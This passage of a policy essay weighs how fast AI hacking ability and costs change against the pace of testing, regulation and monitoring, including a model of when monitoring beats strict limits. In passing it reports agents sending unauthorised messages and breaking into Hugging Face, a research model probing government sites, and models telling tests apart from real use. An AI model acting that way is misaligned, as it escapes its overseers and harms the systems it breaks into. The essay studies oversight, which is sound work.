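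The longer-run rate was slower, at a little less than two doublings a year from 2019 through 2025 (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). In January 2026, Cotra predicted that the longest horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. Claude Opus 4.5 had the longest at the time, at about five hours. Opus 4.6 came out two and a half months after Opus 4.5 and scored about 12 hours, and by March Cotra thought the prediction was much too low. However, METR had so few long tasks that the 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours.

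The doubling time of AI time horizons is more dependable than the estimated horizon of any one model. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, repeated METR's analysis while allowing for uncertainty in how long people take to complete the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

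Some doublings may still be harder than others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that AI advances much more easily from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks than from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases. METR's chart also covers software tasks in general, so the four-month doubling time is only a rough guide to how fast hacking ability grows.

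AI progress may be speeding up. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI contributes to Anthropic's own research. According to the summary in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), its main finding is that capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. At double the speed, as much progress happens during a 90-day review as used to happen during a 180-day review. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so the estimate is hard for outsiders to check.

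Zero Energy took five months to design, build and secure, and new models now arrive much less than five months apart. OpenAI introduced GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, followed by GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.1 Terra and, in November, GPT-6.2 (Keverenge, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*). Zero Energy failed to stop either Astra model the first time AISI used it. Henry de Zoete, AISI's chief executive, said the institute had expected it to hold for much longer.

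AI does not yet seem to speed up the building of tests in the same way. Newsroom America reports that when METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff judged none of them useful. The full title of METR's account of the November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds that these capabilities are "getting harder to measure".

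### How quickly attacks could become cheaper

Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. If the same trend held for the attack on Zero Energy, its cost after *t* days would be:

cost = $168 × 13^(−t/365)

The attack's cost would fall by 19%, to $136, during a 30-day review and by 47%, to $89, during a 90-day review. After a year, the attack would cost about $13.

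*The Price of Progress* (2025) cites research in which the cost fell 24.5-fold a year on one mathematics benchmark and 3.23-fold on another. At those rates, the cost would fall by 55% or 25% in 90 days. Costs for the latest models have fallen faster than the 13-fold trend. GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost on Zero Energy was 61% below that of GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had introduced about two months earlier. At a 13-fold yearly rate, that drop would take more than four months. Rojas (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*, reports a similar drop on a test of professional work, where the newer model scored higher at less than a third of the cost.

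Attacks may well not follow the benchmark trend. A benchmark stays the same from year to year, but a network's owner can fix the flaw that made a $168 attack possible. The attacker also has other costs, such as gaining initial access, getting past safeguards and making money from stolen data. If these came to $5,000, a fall in the model's cost from $168 to $13 would reduce the total by only 3%. Criminals who use stolen access keys already pay nothing for the model.

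A model's first success at an attack matters more than later drops in the attack's cost. With GPT-5.6 Sol, the attack on Zero Energy failed no matter how much AISI spent, while with GPT-6 Astra it succeeded at a cost of $429. A review before release can detect a new capability like this, but it can do little about falling prices, which will continue after the review ends.

### How soon open-weight models catch up

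In mid-2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated that the best open-weight models, which developers cannot monitor, trailed the best closed models by 4 to 7 months. The gap had been 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025.

The lower figure comes from 70 short tasks, on which the Chinese model GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well as Opus 4.6, released in February. The higher figure comes from a range called The Last Ones, where GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, released the previous November. AISI considers the range comparison weaker evidence because it has fewer ranges than short tasks.

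If the same lag applied to GPT-6.2 Astra, an open-weight model would match it between March and June 2027. AISI cautions against this kind of prediction because its estimate does not show whether open models will repeat the unusually large jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April.

Open models can also be much cheaper. On tasks that both models always solved, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 a task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12, a 2.5-fold fall in four months that is close to Epoch AI's trend. Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28, a 45-fold fall in five months. But DeepSeek V4-Pro is less useful for long attacks, since it did worse on The Last Ones than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older.

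Capable models take longer to reach home computers. Epoch AI's *top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* estimates that the best open models that run on a consumer graphics card are at most a year behind the frontier. The estimate uses general benchmarks, none of which measures hacking.

### How long testers get before release

An unusually detailed timetable is available for GPT-6.2 Astra. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes an outside assessment of the risk that people would misuse the model in biology. SecureBio received access on October 26 and delivered preliminary findings four days later. OpenAI supplied updated versions on November 6, SecureBio finished its report on November 13, and OpenAI released the model publicly on November 17.

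The assessment led to at least one change. SecureBio found that an early version, with some of its outer safeguards switched off, rarely refused a set of dangerous requests, and OpenAI then provided a version that refused all of them. Testing can therefore be useful even in less than three weeks, but SecureBio had only seven days between receiving the updated versions and delivering its final report.

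AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy from November 10 to 13. At the median pace, 12 runs would take nearly eight days one after another, so AISI must have run several at once. More computers can shorten the testing, but not the months needed to design a range. AISI published the results two weeks after the public release.

A developer can start its own checks earlier than an outsider can. In August, OpenAI wrote that preliminary tests of GPT-6 Astra could not rule out "Critical" cyber capability. Under OpenAI's rules, a model is Critical if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help. OpenAI had this warning before it released the model in September. An outsider who receives a nearly finished model has much less time to respond to such a warning.

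### What changes after a test ends

A model may change between early review and public use. According to Keverenge, OpenAI said some early reviewers of GPT-6.2 had missed last-minute improvements. An update can matter even when the model keeps its name. Yellow's *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview solved The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, up from 3 of 10 for the earlier version. With so few attempts, chance could explain the difference. But in 3 of 10 attempts, the newer version also solved a second range, an industrial control system called Cooling Tower, which no earlier model had solved.

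Users can also get more from an unchanged model. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, describe three ways:

- They can let the model do more computing while it works. DeepSeek-V3.2 beat the generally stronger Gemini 3 on several benchmarks by using 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens.
- They can surround it with better tools, instructions or other agents. The hackers in the GTG-1002 campaign did this with Claude Code.
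- They can give it something the testers lacked, such as secret data about software flaws.

AISI's April test illustrates the first of these. It limited each run to 100 million tokens, and Mythos Preview's performance was still improving at that limit. The result was therefore a minimum for what the model could do, and a user with a larger token budget might get better results.

Goemans and colleagues acknowledge the objection that the underlying model still limits what better tools or more computing can achieve. The Zero Energy results support this objection, since GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded and GPT-6 Astra always did. They reply that as widely available models improve, more people can reach a dangerous level by adding tools and computing, even if the most advanced abilities remain confined to frontier models.

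Combinations of agents are the hardest part to keep up with. Suppose 20 agents with different owners use the same marketplace, and each gets a new model every three months. There are 190 possible pairs, and each update changes 19 of them. With 80 updates a year, rechecking every changed pair would require 1,520 tests, or about 29 a week. Checking groups of three or more would require still more tests. Testers could focus on the most common or most dangerous combinations, but they would have to know which agents were interacting.

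### How long rules take

Governments can act fairly quickly when they only ask for access. Around the start of June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order that asks AI developers to give the federal government 30 days with advanced models before public release. The order came about two months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, which had alarmed officials. Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* reports that an earlier draft asked for 90 days. The final order gave agencies 60 days to set up a classified process for deciding which models it covers. That deadline came roughly four months after the announcement of Mythos Preview, or one doubling on METR's chart.

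Legislation is much slower. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and the Act entered into force in August 2024. At a little less than two doublings a year, the time horizon would have grown about 60-fold in that time.

The table shows how much would change during shorter periods if task length doubled every four months and costs fell 13-fold a year.

| Process | Length | Growth in task length | Fall in cost |
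|---|---|---|---|
| AISI's test of GPT-6.2 Astra | 4 days | 2% | 3% |
| SecureBio's assessment | 18 days | 11% | 12% |
| Early access under the US order | 30 days | 19% | 19% |
| Setting up the US classified process | 60 days | 41% | 34% |
| Early access in the US draft | 90 days | 67% | 47% |
| Building Zero Energy | 5 months | 138% | 66% |

A test that takes days or weeks is fast enough if it is hard enough and already exists when a worrying model appears, but building one at that point is too slow. Longer reviews give testers more time to find problems, but they can outlast the gap between releases. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra were about two months apart, so a 90-day review of the first would still have been under way when the second was ready. OpenAI would have had to delay the newer model or let the reviews overlap.

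### Whether speed also helps defenders

Defenders can use the same models to find and fix flaws before attackers exploit them. By September 2026, software makers were issuing security patches at a record rate, which is some evidence that defenders are doing so.

Finding flaws is only the first step, however. A defender benefits from early access to a model if:

time to find a flaw + time to write a patch + time to install it < head start over attackers

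If these steps take 10, 20 and 60 days, the defender needs 90 days, so a 30-day head start is too short. If an equally capable open-weight model comes out four months after the closed one, the defender has enough time, but only against attackers who cannot misuse the closed model in the meantime. When this lag shrank from 6–10 months to 4–7, defenders lost two or three months of preparation.

AI can make finding and repairing flaws much faster without doing much to speed up the installation of the repairs. A record number of patches shows that software makers are finding and repairing flaws, but not how many customers have installed the repairs. A hospital or water company may have to test an update and schedule a shutdown before installing it, and many have few staff to do this.

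OpenAI has offered help to organisations in this position. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts $1bn behind cyber defence for water utilities and community banks* describes a six-month programme of subsidised AI tools, training and technical support. OpenAI announced the programme on the day it released GPT-6 Astra, so the offer itself gave these organisations no head start with that model.

The US order asks for early access for some operators of critical infrastructure. It also directs the government to hire more security specialists through the Tech Force, a programme that began in December 2025 and had brought in just ten people by late May.

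## Should oversight begin before harm is shown?

A government that prepares tests before a dangerous model exists is acting before anyone has shown harm, and many people object to that. Their objections are much stronger against some kinds of oversight than others.

People also disagree about whether harm has already occurred. *Why 'AI swarms' have some experts calling for stricter regulation* (Wright, 2026) quotes the technology commentator Carmi Levy, who called that summer's events "fairly benign" and said that no one's systems were really being broken into. The break-in at Hugging Face contradicts the second claim. Levy was mainly worried about future harm, once people with bad intentions used the same technology.

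### Two dilemmas about timing

David Collingridge described what is now called the Collingridge dilemma in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can change it easily but cannot predict its effects. By the time the effects are clear, businesses and households depend on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. For example, a company could forbid its agents to deal with other companies' agents today with little disruption. If, in five years, its suppliers accept orders only through agents, the same ban would halt its business.

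Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in the *International AI Safety Report*. AI changes quickly, but researchers need time to collect and assess evidence about its effects. Policymakers who act too early may entrench measures that don't work, and those who wait for conclusive evidence may leave society exposed to serious harm.

The dilemmas differ in why waiting is a problem. In Collingridge's dilemma, control becomes harder. In the evidence dilemma, harm can occur while researchers gather evidence, even if control remains easy. A developer can withdraw a hosted model, so Collingridge's problem is fairly mild there, but criminals may misuse the model for months before anyone can prove the misuse. The developer of an open-weight model loses control of it on the day of release, before anyone has come to depend on it.

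Waiting may not bring much better evidence. Bengio and colleagues report that models have become more likely to distinguish tests from real use, so tests before release could miss a dangerous ability.

Collingridge recommended introducing technologies gradually and keeping them flexible, so that people could learn quickly and correct mistakes easily. He did not conclude that governments should ban any technology that had not been proved safe.

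### The case for acting early

One argument for starting oversight before harm is shown is that some harm is irreversible. Nobody can recall published weights or make stolen records secret again, but a government can repeal an unnecessary rule, though perhaps not easily. The argument is strongest for open-weight releases and thefts of personal data. It is weaker for an attack that shuts down a company's computers for a day, because the company can restore them.

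Governments also need time to prepare. Winter and Bullock (2026) point out in *Radical Optionality* that it takes years to hire scarce experts, set up secure testing and write flexible legal powers. If that work starts only when the danger is unmistakable, it will probably finish too late. The US Tech Force hired ten people in about its first six months, which suggests that they are right about hiring.

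Winter and Bullock want governments to avoid heavy regulation for now but spend almost without limit on staff, information and legal powers. They argue that AI might change the world so much that a 95% chance of wasting the money on a given measure would be acceptable. This argument would justify nearly any expense with a small chance of helping, and it gives no way to choose between such expenses. The more modest point about preparation time does not depend on this argument.

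Another argument is that evidence will stay missing unless somebody has to collect it. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, give several reasons why the existing evidence is incomplete:

- Companies decide what to disclose. When Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened users in 2023, the company fixed the problem but never published a report on its causes.
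- Lawyers advise companies not to write down dangers, because a court might later see the documents.
- Researchers study what they can measure, and many effects on society are hard to reproduce in a laboratory.
- A good record can hide a serious risk. The space shuttle Challenger completed nine flights before it exploded on its tenth launch.

Nine successful flights prove little about safety. If each flight had a 10% chance of disaster, the chance of all nine being safe would still be 0.9^9, or about 39%.

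The recorded AI incidents fit this account fairly well. OpenAI was not monitoring the reasoning of the agents that attacked Hugging Face, and outside researchers had to search for the messages that agents left on public websites. A government that relied on companies to volunteer such evidence might not have received it for a long time.

Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive rules, which cover what developers may do, from process rules, which cover how they do it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is substantive and a requirement to print nutrition facts is a process rule. They accept that poor understanding can be a reason to postpone a substantive rule, but argue that it is a reason to introduce process rules, because these produce the missing information.

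They propose 15 such measures, including registers of advanced models, outside risk assessments, reports on how people use models after release, documented shutdown procedures and protection for whistleblowers. None of the seven jurisdictions they compared in February 2025 had adopted all 15. The United Kingdom and the United States had each fully adopted only one, a government institute to study AI.

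Casper and colleagues call the downside of registration "practically negligible" because the worst outcome is some extra paperwork. This is plausible for registration, but an outside assessment costs more and can delay a release. A developer might also file accurate documents that reveal very little. Casper and colleagues would let courts compare a company's documents with its competitors', which could discourage such filings. However, most of the measures concern one developer's systems, and separate documents about each model would not show what happens when models from different companies interact.

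### The case for waiting

Early rules often address the wrong problem. Winter and Bullock, who favour early preparation, use this as an argument against early restrictions. Their example is the US Audio Home Recording Act of 1992, a home-taping law that personal computers soon made mostly obsolete. Rules are also hard to remove, because companies and agencies organise their work around them.

A government could make a similar mistake with groups of agents. If one had responded to the warnings of early 2025 by limiting each customer to ten agents, the limit would have hindered ordinary programming teams and would not have prevented the Hugging Face incident, which began in OpenAI's own tests.

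Restrictions can also prevent useful work. A limit on groups of agents would restrict defenders more than attackers, because a hospital's security contractor would probably obey it, while a criminal with an open-weight model could ignore it.

Large companies may benefit from rules that hurt their smaller rivals. If compliance costs $2 million a year, that is 0.4% of revenue for a company that takes in $500 million and 20% for one that takes in $10 million. Governments can exempt small companies, but an exempt company might release a very capable model.

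A broader argument for patience is that society adapts to new technology. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI with electricity and the internet, and reject treating it as a separate, potentially superintelligent species. They expect fields where mistakes can kill people to adopt AI slowly, perhaps over decades, which would give hospitals and power companies time to notice and correct problems.

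Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI to keep improving quickly, but think that people and organisations will determine how fast it changes society. They agree that slowing down "can buy valuable time", but object to making the status quo a goal, and mention resistance to self-driving cars even though the cars are safer than human drivers. Because they also expect highly capable models to remain widely available, they want governments to put more effort into resilience, the ability to withstand and recover from harm, which they call the most neglected defence.

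The argument about slow adoption works better for accidents than for misuse. A hospital must train staff and test a system before relying on it, but a criminal does not. The lone activist behind GTG-50029 attacked 42 targets without needing any institution to change. Slow institutions also delay defences such as security patches. If Kapoor and colleagues are right that institutions change slowly, governments should start strengthening defences early, even if they hold back on restrictions.

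### The dispute over evidence-based policy

Rishi Bommasani, who co-wrote *The missing quadrant*, has also been central to an argument about how much evidence regulation needs. In 2024, Bommasani and 16 others published *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy*. They wrote that if policymakers choose hard-to-reverse policies, the risks "should meet a high evidentiary standard".

Casper and colleagues objected that the article's plan was too vague, since nobody could tell when its four milestones had been reached. They warned that tobacco and fossil-fuel companies had used calls for more evidence to delay regulation for years. They also pointed out that five of the article's authors had undisclosed ties to companies.

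The history is a good reason to ask who benefits from a delay, but it does not show that a particular call for evidence is insincere. The two groups also agree on more than the argument suggests, since both are more cautious about restrictions than about measures that gather information. Bommasani and the co-authors later disclosed the company ties and made more specific proposals. They want governments to encourage testing before release, monitor harm after release, protect independent researchers from legal action and require large developers to publish more about their safety practices. All of these have close equivalents among the 15 measures.

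They also want governments to strengthen defences that work whether or not an attacker uses AI. Better-protected software prevents ordinary break-ins too, so the effort would still be useful if the AI threat turned out to be smaller than expected.

### If-then commitments

An if-then commitment links a possible finding to a response that people choose in advance. A developer might promise that if a model can break into a well-defended network without help, the company will not release it until certain safeguards work. People who disagree about when such a model will appear can still agree on what to do if it does.

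Bengio and colleagues report that 12 companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, and that several include if-then commitments. But before a model is released, there is no established procedure for an outsider to check the developer's decision that a risk is acceptable.

A commitment also has to cover inconclusive tests. In 2025, several developers could not rule out that new models might help novices make biological weapons, so they released the models with additional safeguards. OpenAI faced the same difficulty in August 2026 when it tested the hacking ability of GPT-6 Astra. If safeguards apply only after a test proves the danger, a weak test makes a model look safer than it is.

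Most such thresholds concern what one model can do, but a developer could write one for groups. It could, for example, require staff to stop a test if agents that should be working separately start exchanging messages, and to resume only when someone has found out why. OpenAI staff noticed unauthorised messages in late May 2026, about six weeks before the attack on Hugging Face began. Such a commitment would have required them to investigate even if they thought the messages unimportant.

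### The value of keeping options open

In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher considered whether to develop a piece of wilderness that nobody could later restore. If people will learn more about its value, preserving it has an extra benefit, because they can still choose either way later. Economists call this benefit option value, and it exists even for someone who has no particular dislike of risk.

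Suppose a developer is deciding whether to publish a model's weights. In this invented example, publication brings society a benefit of 10 this year and 10 next year, but there is a 30% chance that it will also cause harm of 50 next year. Publishing now has an expected value of:

10 + 10 − 0.3 × 50 = 5

If the developer waits a year and learns whether the model is dangerous, it will publish only in the 70% of cases where the model is safe. Waiting is worth 0.7 × 10 = 7. Publishing immediately looked worthwhile on its own, but it is worth 2 less than waiting.

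This result depends on learning something during the year. If nobody tests the model, the developer will face the same 30% risk with only one year of benefits left. Publishing would then be worth 10 − 15 = −5, so the developer would keep the weights private and get nothing. It would have done better to publish at the start, so a pause without research can be worse than no pause.

### How fast to adopt a risky technology

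Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, apply this kind of reasoning to a whole economy. Each sector can use an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. Their main example makes these assumptions:

- There is a 20% chance that the new technology will eventually cause a disaster. If a disaster is coming, it arrives after 20 years on average.
- When it arrives, each sector that uses the technology has a 50% chance of being unable to switch back.
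- The yearly damage in a sector is between one and five times what the sector produces, and it grows as the technology improves.
- People become more confident as time passes without a disaster, regardless of how many sectors use the technology.

The last assumption gives a formula for the chance that a disaster is still to come after *t* quiet years:

0.2e^(−0.05t) / (0.2e^(−0.05t) + 0.8)

This falls from 20% to about 13% after 10 years, 8% after 20 and 3% after 40. A sector should switch when its immediate gain exceeds the expected loss from getting stuck. At the start, the chance of a disaster that traps a given sector is low, at 0.20 × 0.05 × 0.5, or 0.5% a year, but the damage would be permanent.

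Full adoption takes about 40 years in their example if the new technology grows by 2.6% a year, and almost 60 years if it grows by 3.8%. It may seem odd that a better technology should spread more slowly. The reason is that the damage grows along with the technology. Consider a sector where the damage is five times the output, so that the net loss is four times the output. With future losses discounted at 4% a year, the total is:

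4 / (0.04 − growth rate)

At 2.6% growth, this is about 286 times one year's output. At 3.8%, it is 2,000 times.

The 60-year figure depends heavily on the discount rate being only just above the growth rate, so it should not be taken as a forecast. With a discount rate of 6%, the loss at 3.8% growth would be 182 times one year's output instead of 2,000. The effect of growth also reverses when damages are smaller than the technology's benefits. Acemoglu and Lensman advise caution about their conclusions.

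Acemoglu and Lensman's finding that a company will adopt the technology too soon if it bears only part of the damage is less sensitive to these numbers. This applies to interacting agents, since a company whose agent passes on a harmful instruction does not pay for the damage to everyone else. They suggest taxes on use, or temporary bans in the sectors where a disaster would do the most harm. They add that if regulation can prevent misuse, faster adoption may be better.

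Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, assumes instead that people discover harm only by using the technology, and that wider use makes them more likely to notice it. Suppose AI produces a benefit of 10 in each of two periods, with a 40% chance that it also does damage of 30 in each. Adopting it everywhere in the first period has an expected value of 10 − 12 = −2, but reveals whether it is harmful. If people can abandon a harmful technology, they will use it in the second period only if it is safe, which adds an expected 0.6 × 10 = 6. Ignoring discounting, the total is −2 + 6 = 4, so adoption is worthwhile. If they cannot abandon it, they face the expected loss of 2 twice, and the total is −4.

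The two papers disagree mainly about whether people learn by waiting or by using AI. People probably learn both ways. Laboratory tests reveal some dangers, but the route to the Hugging Face attack became clear only after agents had taken it. Because use reveals a danger only if someone is watching, anyone who wants rapid adoption for the sake of learning should also want monitoring from the start.

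### When monitoring pays and when limits pay

A small example can show how strong the evidence must be for different measures. Suppose interacting agents may cause a loss of 100, with probability *p*. Monitoring costs 2 and halves the loss. A strict limit on what agents may do costs 20, including the useful work it prevents, and avoids 90% of the loss. The expected costs are:

- No action: 100p
- Monitoring: 2 + 50p
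- Strict limit: 20 + 10p

Monitoring is better than no action when *p* is above 4% (50*p* > 2). The strict limit is better than no action when *p* is above about 22% (90*p* > 20), and better than monitoring only when *p* is above 45% (40*p* > 18).

| Probability of the loss | No action | Monitoring | Strict limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2 | 3 | 20.2 |
| 10% | 10 | 7 | 21 |
| 30% | 30 | 17 | 23 |
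| 60% | 60 | 32 | 26 |

At 30%, the strict limit is better than no action but worse than monitoring. Policymakers who consider only a ban or no action could therefore choose a ban when a less restrictive measure would have been better.

In their 2024 book *AI Snake Oil*, Narayanan and Kapoor reject estimates of the probability of catastrophe from very advanced AI because there is no past data to calibrate them. This is a fair objection to any precise value of *p*, but the example only requires judging whether *p* is above 4%, which is easier than deciding whether it is 7% or 12%. The experts surveyed by Saeri and colleagues put the chance of a multi-agent catastrophe by 2030 at between 5% and 10%, even with practical efforts to prevent it. If those figures are double what they should be, the correct range is 2.5–5%, which falls partly below 4%, and the case for monitoring is no longer clear.

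The thresholds also depend on the size of the loss. If the loss is 1,000 instead of 100 and the costs stay the same, all three fall by a factor of ten, to 0.4%, 2.2% and 4.5%. Monitoring is still justified before the strict limit, but the limit now requires much weaker evidence.

The quality of monitoring matters even more. If monitoring prevents only 10% of the loss, it is worthwhile above a probability of 20%, but the strict limit becomes the better choice at 22.5%, so monitoring is almost never the best option. Open-weight models are close to this case, so overseeing them depends mostly on the decision about whether to release the weights. The cost of the limit also changes the answer. A limit that only blocks agents from a few dangerous tools, and so costs 5 instead of 20, beats monitoring above 7.5%.

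So far, the example has ignored the information that monitoring provides. Suppose monitoring prevents no harm by itself but always gives a warning in time to impose the strict limit. The government then imposes the limit only when the danger is real, and the expected cost is 2 + 30p. Monitoring is now worthwhile when the probability of danger is above 2.9%, and imposing the limit from the start is better only above 90%.

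Real monitoring is less reliable. If it detects half of the dangers, its expected cost is 2 + 65p, and the two thresholds become 5.7% and about 33%. If false alarms also lead to the strict limit in one harmless case in ten, the expected cost rises by almost 2, nearly as much as the fixed cost of monitoring. Low-cost measures that produce information should usually start earlier than restrictions, but only if they detect a good share of the harm and someone has the power to act on the warning.

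### Two cases where oversight came afterwards

Interactions between computers caused harm long before there were AI agents. On November 2, 1988, Robert Tappan Morris, a Cornell graduate student, released a worm, a program that copied itself from one computer to another across the internet. Morris apparently did not intend to damage the computers, but some accumulated so many copies that they slowed down or stopped. A common, rough estimate is that the worm reached 6,000 of the 60,000 computers then on the internet.

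Administrators had no central place to share warnings and repairs. Some disconnected their computers, which protected them from the worm but also cut them off from advice about removing it. Later that month, the US defence research agency DARPA set up the Computer Emergency Response Team (CERT) at Carnegie Mellon University to coordinate responses to future incidents. CERT could advise people but not give them orders, and it provided the coordination that had been missing. A law against computer misuse already existed, and a jury convicted Morris under it in 1990.

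The second case is the "flash crash" of May 6, 2010. A trading program began to sell about $4.1 billion of contracts tied to the US stock market, regardless of price. Other automated traders bought the contracts and quickly resold them, largely to one another. In one 14-second period they traded more than 27,000 contracts, but their combined holdings changed by only about 200. The Dow Jones index fell by almost 1,000 points during the day, then recovered most of the loss within minutes. An automatic five-second pause in trading helped to stop the fall in the contracts' price, faster than any person could have intervened.

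The US already had circuit breakers, which pause trading after a large fall, but this fall was too small to trigger them. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock market, responded with new circuit breakers and a database, called an audit trail, that lets regulators follow orders across the whole market.

| Event | Response | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Morris worm, November 2, 1988 | DARPA founds CERT, November 1988 | Under a month |
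| Flash crash, May 6, 2010 | SEC approves pauses for individual large stocks, June 10, 2010 | 5 weeks |
| Flash crash | SEC adopts the rule for an audit trail, July 2012 | 26 months |
| Flash crash | Price limits for individual stocks and revised market-wide circuit breakers take effect, April 2013 | 35 months |
| Flash crash | Brokers begin reporting to the audit trail, June 2020 | 10 years |

The SEC could approve the first pauses quickly because it already supervised the exchanges, which already had the means to stop trading. The audit trail took far longer because many companies had to agree on what to record and build the systems to report it. Measures that gather information can therefore be the slowest to put in place, even when they restrict almost nothing, which is a strong reason to start on them early.

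The crash also shows why records matter for telling misuse from accidents. In 2015, almost five years later, US prosecutors charged the British trader Navinder Sarao with market manipulation that they said had contributed to the crash. Sarao pleaded guilty in 2016, but economists disagree about how much his manipulation contributed.

The comparison with AI agents has limits. The exchanges cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at absurd prices during the crash, but the theft of a database can't be undone. The SEC had authority over every US stock exchange, whereas agents that interact on the open internet may have owners in many countries and no common regulator. AI also changes much faster than stock markets did. If the length of tasks that agents can complete keeps doubling every four months, it will double six times in 26 months, the time the SEC took to adopt its audit-trail rule.

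Both failures were also obvious within hours. Harm from agents can take longer to notice, as it did at OpenAI, and people who misuse agents have good reason to hide what they are doing. A successful influence campaign might never cause a visible crisis, so a government that waited for one might never start monitoring.

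## When do today's rules make oversight begin?

As of December 2026, the main rules on frontier models start to apply when a model is trained or released, or when an incident occurs. None of them starts to apply because AI systems have begun to interact. The European Union and California have binding laws in force, and laws in New York and Illinois take effect on January 1, 2027. The US federal government mostly asks developers to cooperate voluntarily. Developers have also set their own triggers, some of which come earlier than any in the law.

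The break-in at Hugging Face is a useful test of all these rules because it involved an unreleased model, a large group of agents and no malicious user.

### Before and during training

The EU's AI Act has the earliest binding trigger. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its developer used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations to train it. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that threshold, or of learning that the model will reach it. Developers reserve computing power long before a training run, so they usually know in advance whether a model will reach the threshold.

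A large developer crosses the threshold quickly. Suppose it trains a model on 100,000 chips, each of which performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. The time needed is:

10^25 / (100,000 × 4 × 10^14) = 250,000 seconds, or about 2.9 days

For the biggest companies, the trigger therefore works much like registration at the start of training. A developer can argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite its size. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing a systemic risk, based on factors such as its autonomy and the tools it can use.

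Developers of models with systemic risk must evaluate them, assess and reduce the risks, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

California's law, SB 53, has been in force since January 2026. It covers anyone who has begun to train a model with more than 10^26 operations, or who intends to use that many. In the example above, training reaches that threshold after about 29 days. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million have heavier duties. They must publish a framework that explains how they assess and manage catastrophic risk, but they don't need permission to train. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, or about 0.2% of annual revenue for a company just above the $500 million threshold.

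SB 53 treats a single incident as a catastrophe only if it contributes to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. A scam that costs 200,000 people a total of $10 million would reach only a hundredth of the property-damage threshold.

Training compute is also a poor guide to harm from interacting AI systems. Running 1,200 copies of a model does not increase its training compute, and someone could build a large group of agents from models that all fall below both thresholds.

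Some developers' own practices reach further into training. On September 20, 2026, OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models after a research model gained limited internet access. The company said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). On that wording, OpenAI alone judged when the safeguards were good enough. It was the company's second pause in three months. Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026) dates the restart to October 1.

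During the pause, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. It argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before they continue any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns from rewards. Ideally, these documents would amount to a safety case, the kind of evidence-based argument about risk that the aviation and nuclear industries use. OpenAI calls this standard an aspiration and doubts that anyone can yet make AI safety cases as rigorous as aviation's.

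In November, OpenAI described its arrangements in *Managing frontier AI risk*. Frontier training now runs without live internet access, and its strongest models continually test the containment. After a halt order, a central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds. Work also stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

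These measures would make another break-in like the one at Hugging Face much harder, but they would do less about how it began. In May, OpenAI's agents left messages for one another in software they shared inside the company. An alarm triggered by internet contact would not have gone off.

A developer that pauses alone may fall behind its competitors. On December 1, *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) described OpenAI's proposal that all leading developers prove their safeguards are adequate at a series of agreed capability thresholds. The first check would concern how well people can monitor a model. OpenAI did not specify the threshold or what a developer would have to do to pass.

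A looser agreement already exists. On September 29, the heads or senior executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists its four layers:

1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and how they behave, during both training and deployment.
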